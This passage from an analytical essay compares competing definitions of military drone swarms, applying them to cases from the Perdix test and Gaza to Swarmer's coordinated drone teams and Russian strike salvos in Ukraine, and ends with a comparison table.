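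The Gaza swarm is far from this category. It was small, people controlled the targeting, and other weapons carried out the strikes. The monograph states that an unarmed swarm "is clearly no weapon". Kallenborn has not always been so clear about this limit. The abstract of the handbook chapter calls drone swarms in general "new weapons of mass destruction", while the 2024 brief calls them "potential future" ones.

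Labelling AFADS weapons of mass destruction would have some legal effect. The Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty forbid countries to station such weapons in certain places, and neither defines the term. If AFADS qualify, a country could not leave them on the ocean floor, but the treaties would not stop an army from releasing them over a city. Kallenborn also expects the label to influence decisions about going to war. He cites a 2012 poll in which 17 per cent of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, rising to 63 per cent if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. However, the poll was about chemical weapons, and the public might not react the same way to drones with a new label.

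One objection rests on the definition of weapons of mass destruction that the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments adopted in 1948 (the monograph credits it to the General Assembly in 1946). The weapons scholar Seth Carus regards this definition as authoritative. It covers nuclear, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect". It does not mention whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians. By this standard, a huge swarm under human control might qualify while a small AFADS would not, so Kallenborn's distinction would no longer hold.

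Kallenborn replies that the standard is useless because chemical and biological weapons vary so much. An assassin killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov with a single pellet of ricin, and if a new weapon needs only to match that, a handgun is a weapon of mass destruction. But Kallenborn sets aside tiny swarms, arguing that almost any weapon of mass destruction can be reduced to a trivial size. By the same reasoning, he should set aside the ricin pellet. If we judge both kinds of weapon by the most harm they can do, his own findings weaken his case, since he concedes that swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction and that defenders have far more ways to stop them. His concern about civilians applies whether or not AFADS count as weapons of mass destruction, and governments could restrict them for that reason alone.

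## Stricter definitions, and the war in Ukraine

Kallenborn's definition is narrower than everyday usage, but some specialists would exclude drones that he accepts. Three months before the fighting in Gaza, Verbruggen wrote that nobody had yet developed a true swarm. Four years later, Bates and Quick (2025) reported in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet — But They Could* that they had interviewed at least a hundred specialists and seen "no evidence of true drone swarming, anywhere".

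### Proto-swarms

Reporters and think-tank writers had described drone swarms over the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh during the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. Verbruggen answered that people had either piloted those drones or programmed them in advance. She took her definition of a swarm from robotics.

Her definition is close to Kallenborn's, but they disagree about the Perdix. She accepts that the drones made decisions without human help, but she writes that the developers were "not there yet" and calls such displays proto-swarms at best. She does not say which condition the Perdix failed, but her doubts seem to concern how little the tests proved. Most research took place in simulations or laboratories, and the few outdoor trials used simple missions, a handful of drones and communications equipment outside the drones. In December 2020, the US military's Golden Horde programme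 tested swarming software on only two weapons, which chose from a playbook of set behaviours and bombed the wrong target.

She also concedes that the boundary is not always clear. One application can command many drones at once, which may look like a swarm even though the drones don't communicate with each other. She thinks Yemeni rebels probably did this in their 2019 drone attacks.

### Red and Blue

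Bates and Quick use a stricter definition. They exclude light shows, groups that follow a leader drone, and a hundred drones under one operator. They write that a genuine swarm is "singular, not plural", and illustrate this with an imaginary battle.

Blue has 500 drones, which fly scripted formations under a single operator. Each drone can attack a nearby enemy and avoid collisions by itself. Red also has 500 drones, but they assess the situation together and assign one drone to each target. Jamming has cut Red off from its headquarters, but its drones still share up-to-date information about the battle over short-range links. If something unexpected happens, Red can make a new plan at once, while Blue has to wait for its operator. If an enemy cuts off that operator, Blue has no one to coordinate its drones.

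A rough calculation shows why sharing a target list matters. Suppose each side faces 500 targets, and each of Blue's 500 drones picks one at random. The chance that no drone picks a particular target is (499/500)^500, or about 37 per cent. Blue would leave about 184 targets unattacked and send two or more drones at many of the others, while Red, with its shared list, would leave none. Real drones would probably choose by distance, so the true figure would differ.

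But a computer on the ground could also give each Blue drone its own target. Red's one-to-one assignment comes from coordination, which a central controller can provide. Doing without a controller helps only when the enemy can jam or destroy it. The example combines the advantages of coordination and of having no controller, and only the second supports a definition that rules out central control.

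Red's drones form what engineers call a distributed system, in which the members keep a shared picture and make decisions together. Large data centres use the same idea to keep a service running when individual computers fail. Each of Red's drones might hold a copy of the same record of which targets exist, which drone has taken each one, and which drones are still flying. The drones periodically compare copies and agree on the next step. If one crashes, the others still have the record and can give its target to a neighbour.

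Agreement is difficult when messages arrive late or not at all. If jamming splits Red into two groups that cannot communicate, both may send a drone to the same target, or neither may. Even five hundred intelligent drones would get in each other's way if they had different information about the battlefield, so Bates and Quick argue that artificial intelligence cannot create a swarm by itself.

Bates and Quick present swarming as the next stage of warfare after melee, mass and manoeuvre, and they think it has not happened yet. Arquilla and Ronfeldt used the same four forms in 2000, but they found swarming among Mongol horsemen.

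### What armed forces buy

Bates and Quick are mainly worried about procurement. When policymakers ask for a swarm, they imagine Red, something like ants or starlings, but contractors offer Blue under the same name. Because the request does not rule out central control, a military can pay for Blue without noticing the difference, and companies that could build Red see no clear demand for it.

Bates and Quick's best evidence concerns bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry. All 25 US Army officers and civilian modernisation staff they interviewed blamed limited bandwidth for the lack of a reliable shared picture at the front. Bates and Quick think this diagnosis is wrong. More bandwidth would help drones reach a distant cloud server, but the drones would then depend on that server and the link to it. They want contracts to specify "consensus-based state management" that works locally,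 without the cloud.

Bates founded and runs Cachai, a start-up that licenses almost exactly this kind of software, and Quick's firm also works on distributed systems. Both have a commercial reason to choose a definition that other companies' products don't meet, and outsiders cannot check their interviews. Still, a buyer should know what a group of drones will do after losing its leader or its operator. A contract could specify that behaviour without using the word "swarm".

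### Where they part from Kallenborn

Bates and Quick do not mention Kallenborn, so any disagreement with him is an inference from the two definitions. Bates and Quick disqualify a group that depends on a central controller or a designated leader. Kallenborn's 2020 definition has no such rule, so drones that adjust their courses to a leader's messages, without a person's instruction, would meet it. He treats a central hub as a weakness that an enemy can attack, which would not disqualify a group as a swarm.

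They also demand more adaptation. Blue's drones meet Kallenborn's low threshold for a swarm if they avoid collisions by exchanging positions, but not if each relies on its own sensors. Bates and Quick do not say which method the drones use, because either way Blue cannot replan as a group when the battle changes.

The remaining dispute is over whether a group of drones can be partly a swarm. Kallenborn sets a low threshold and allows for a wide range of ability above it. Verbruggen sets a higher one, but uses the term "proto-swarm" for groups that have made progress towards it. Bates and Quick call anything short of a distributed system "robotic maneuver en masse", and consider it misleading and dangerous to call it a swarm. Their strict definition suits a buyer who needs the drones to keep working under jamming. It is less useful for following the technology, since it puts the Perdix in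 the same category as a drone light show.

### Three drones and a trench

In September 2025, a month after Bates and Quick's article, The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* reported that Ukraine had been making coordinated drone attacks for much of the past year. The drones used software from Swarmer, a company founded by the Ukrainian engineer Serhii Kupriienko.

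In the report, which Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* quotes at length, a senior Ukrainian officer described a common operation. One drone does reconnaissance, and two others carry small bombs. The operator gives them a zone to search for a Russian trench and the command to engage when they find one. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers. The drones then decide which bomber will attack and when, and can change the order if a battery runs low.

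*Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the same report, adds that the choice of bomber depends on distance, battery power and remaining bombs. The operator can contact the group only once a minute, which gives the enemy less to jam. The operator orders each strike after seeing targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video. According to this summary, a person chooses the targets and the drones work out how to attack them. The headline of Cherevko (2025), *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, does not mention the operator.

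The officer typically used three drones. He said other units had used as many as eight, and Kupriienko said the company had tested the software with up to 25. The officer's unit had used the software more than a hundred times. The analysts the newspaper consulted said these attacks were the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat. Their claim covers only routine use, so it is consistent with Kallenborn's judgement that Israel was the first to use a swarm in combat, in 2021.

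Swarmer's figures are much larger. In September 2025, Kupriienko told Defense One that soldiers had carried out more than 70,000 operations with the software (*This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*). By the following spring, Kryzhanivska's *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (2026) put the total since April 2024 at more than 100,000 missions. Neither total shows how many drones flew together. If each unit used the software a hundred times, reaching 70,000 would take about 700 units. Either some units use it far more than the officer's does, or the company also counts many operations that aren't coordinated attacks.

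Kupriienko has also said that one swarm can now include up to 690 drones. Yet Kryzhanivska reports that the company had spent the previous six or seven months preparing its software for groups of ten or more small attack drones. The figure of 690 therefore looks like a design limit, and the largest group reported in combat is eight drones.

### The founder's definition

Kupriienko is nearly as strict as Bates and Quick. In his definition, every member of a swarm has complete information about all the others and can make decisions independently, with no leader and no single point of failure. In *#95 Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer*, an episode of the podcast The Vertical Space, he said that swarming does not include flying in formation or one operator switching between many drones. Generals kept asking him which formations his drones flew, so he eventually gave up explaining and told his engineers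 to add some.

In his own example, a group of five drones loses one to enemy fire, and the other four regroup and strike from different sides. Public accounts do not show that the three-drone teams in Ukraine can do anything comparable. If Russian soldiers shoot down the reconnaissance drone before it has mapped a route, the two bombers may be able to search on their own, or the mission may be over. If the mission is over, the group has a single point of failure and does not meet its maker's definition.

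These teams do appear to meet Kallenborn's definition, because several drones share an objective, exchange information and change their plan without a person telling them how. A brief search found no statement by Kallenborn on Ukraine's drones from 2025 or 2026, so this conclusion applies his test but is not his own. His October 2024 brief said that only Israel had used a swarm in combat. Ukrainian forces had by then begun using Swarmer's software to lay mines, according to the officer, but the public did not know about it.

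It is harder to say whether Swarmer's drones are autonomous weapons. Kupriienko describes sending ten drones to find and strike tanks or jamming equipment anywhere in a designated area. He argues that the person who assigns the task remains responsible for making sure no civilians are there, as with artillery. But nobody would choose each tank, so the group would be an autonomous weapon. Because it is also an armed swarm, it would be a small AFADS. He has said both that an operator can take over a drone for the final strike and that human intervention in a swarm "becomes impossible". Those statements may describe different versions of the system. The operation against the trench involved much more human control than the search for tanks would.

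### What Russia has not done

Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, told Rozouvan (2026) in July 2026 that Russia had not yet achieved swarming. His assessment appears in *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes. At least once a week, Russia launches a "combination attack" of Shahed-type drones, jet-powered drones, ballistic missiles and loitering munitions, which can circle before they strike. The loitering munitions carry radios that form a mesh network for command and control. Pavlenko still does not call this a swarm, because the drones may take off by the hundred but arrive at different times after 200 kilometres, which gives the defenders time to react.

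Pavlenko also said that swarming software "is not combat proven yet", which conflicts with Swarmer's combat record. Part of the conflict may come from his definition, which requires the drones to strike without an operator's involvement, while Swarmer's bombers wait for a person's command. His wording makes choosing targets part of swarming, whereas Kallenborn keeps it separate from coordination. But Pavlenko may simply think the company's record is less impressive than its mission counts make it seem.

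Other Ukrainian observers reject the word "swarm" for Russia's attacks, though not always for the same reason. In UNN's *Is there a threat of FPV drone strikes on rear cities* (2026), the military expert Oleksandr Kovalenko says the roughly 948 drones that Russia launched on 24 March 2026 were not a swarm because the launches continued for almost 24 hours, or about 40 an hour. His test is whether someone controls the drones simultaneously and in step, and by that standard the Olympics light show might qualify. Veselov (2026), in *Drone Swarms: Where Tactics End and Strategy Begins*, is closer to Kallenborn. He finds no public evidence that hundreds of Shaheds negotiate over targets or reorganise after losses, but he credits Swarmer with elements of real swarm behaviour in small groups only.

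### Partial coordination

Robert Tollast agrees that swarms have not appeared on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, he argues that armed forces should not wait for them. He prefers to talk about one operator controlling many platforms. With a mission-planning application, one person could direct tens of long-range drones, which could change route or turn back when jammed. Tollast cites a 2007 study that put the limit for one operator at five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy. He says a hundred is possible today, which makes Kallenborn's figure of four look even more dated.

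Ukraine's army already uses a simple version. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published in November, describes cargo drones that take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates collision-free routes. The operator can switch between drones with one click and takes manual control for the last few minutes. The ministry says one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month but gives no absolute numbers. It does not call the drones a swarm. Nothing in its description suggests that they redirect one another, so they are probably drones en masse in Kallenborn's terms.

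Central control is also normal outside the military. Fraunhofer's *Innovation From Above* (2026) reports that operators generally control drone groups centrally over mobile networks, for example when inspecting wind farms. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, is still developing a decentralised alternative.

Bates and Quick would put the cargo drones on the Blue side, and they would be right that the drones are vulnerable. Tollast argues that Blue is worth having anyway. An army can act on both arguments if it knows which kind it is buying.

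### Seven cases under three definitions

In the table, the loose definition requires only that many drones flew together. The strict one requires a distributed system, or full swarm behaviour in Verbruggen's sense. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from a definition when the people who hold it haven't judged that specific case.

| Case | Loose | Kallenborn | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2018 | Yes | No: drones en masse | No\* |
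| Olympics light show, 2018 | Yes | No | No |
| Perdix test, 2016 | Yes | Yes | No: a proto-swarm at best |
| Gaza, 2021 | Yes, though the flocks were small\* | Yes: the first swarm in combat | Unknown; Bates and Quick's general denial implies no\* |
| Shahed salvos | Yes | No on fixed routes\*; unknown for drones with mesh radios | No, on public evidence\* |
| Operation Spiderweb, 2025 | Yes | No, on public evidence\* | No, on public evidence\* |
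| Swarmer's teams in Ukraine | Doubtful: usually three drones\* | Yes, if the published accounts are right\* | Unknown: no account describes what happens when a key drone is lost |
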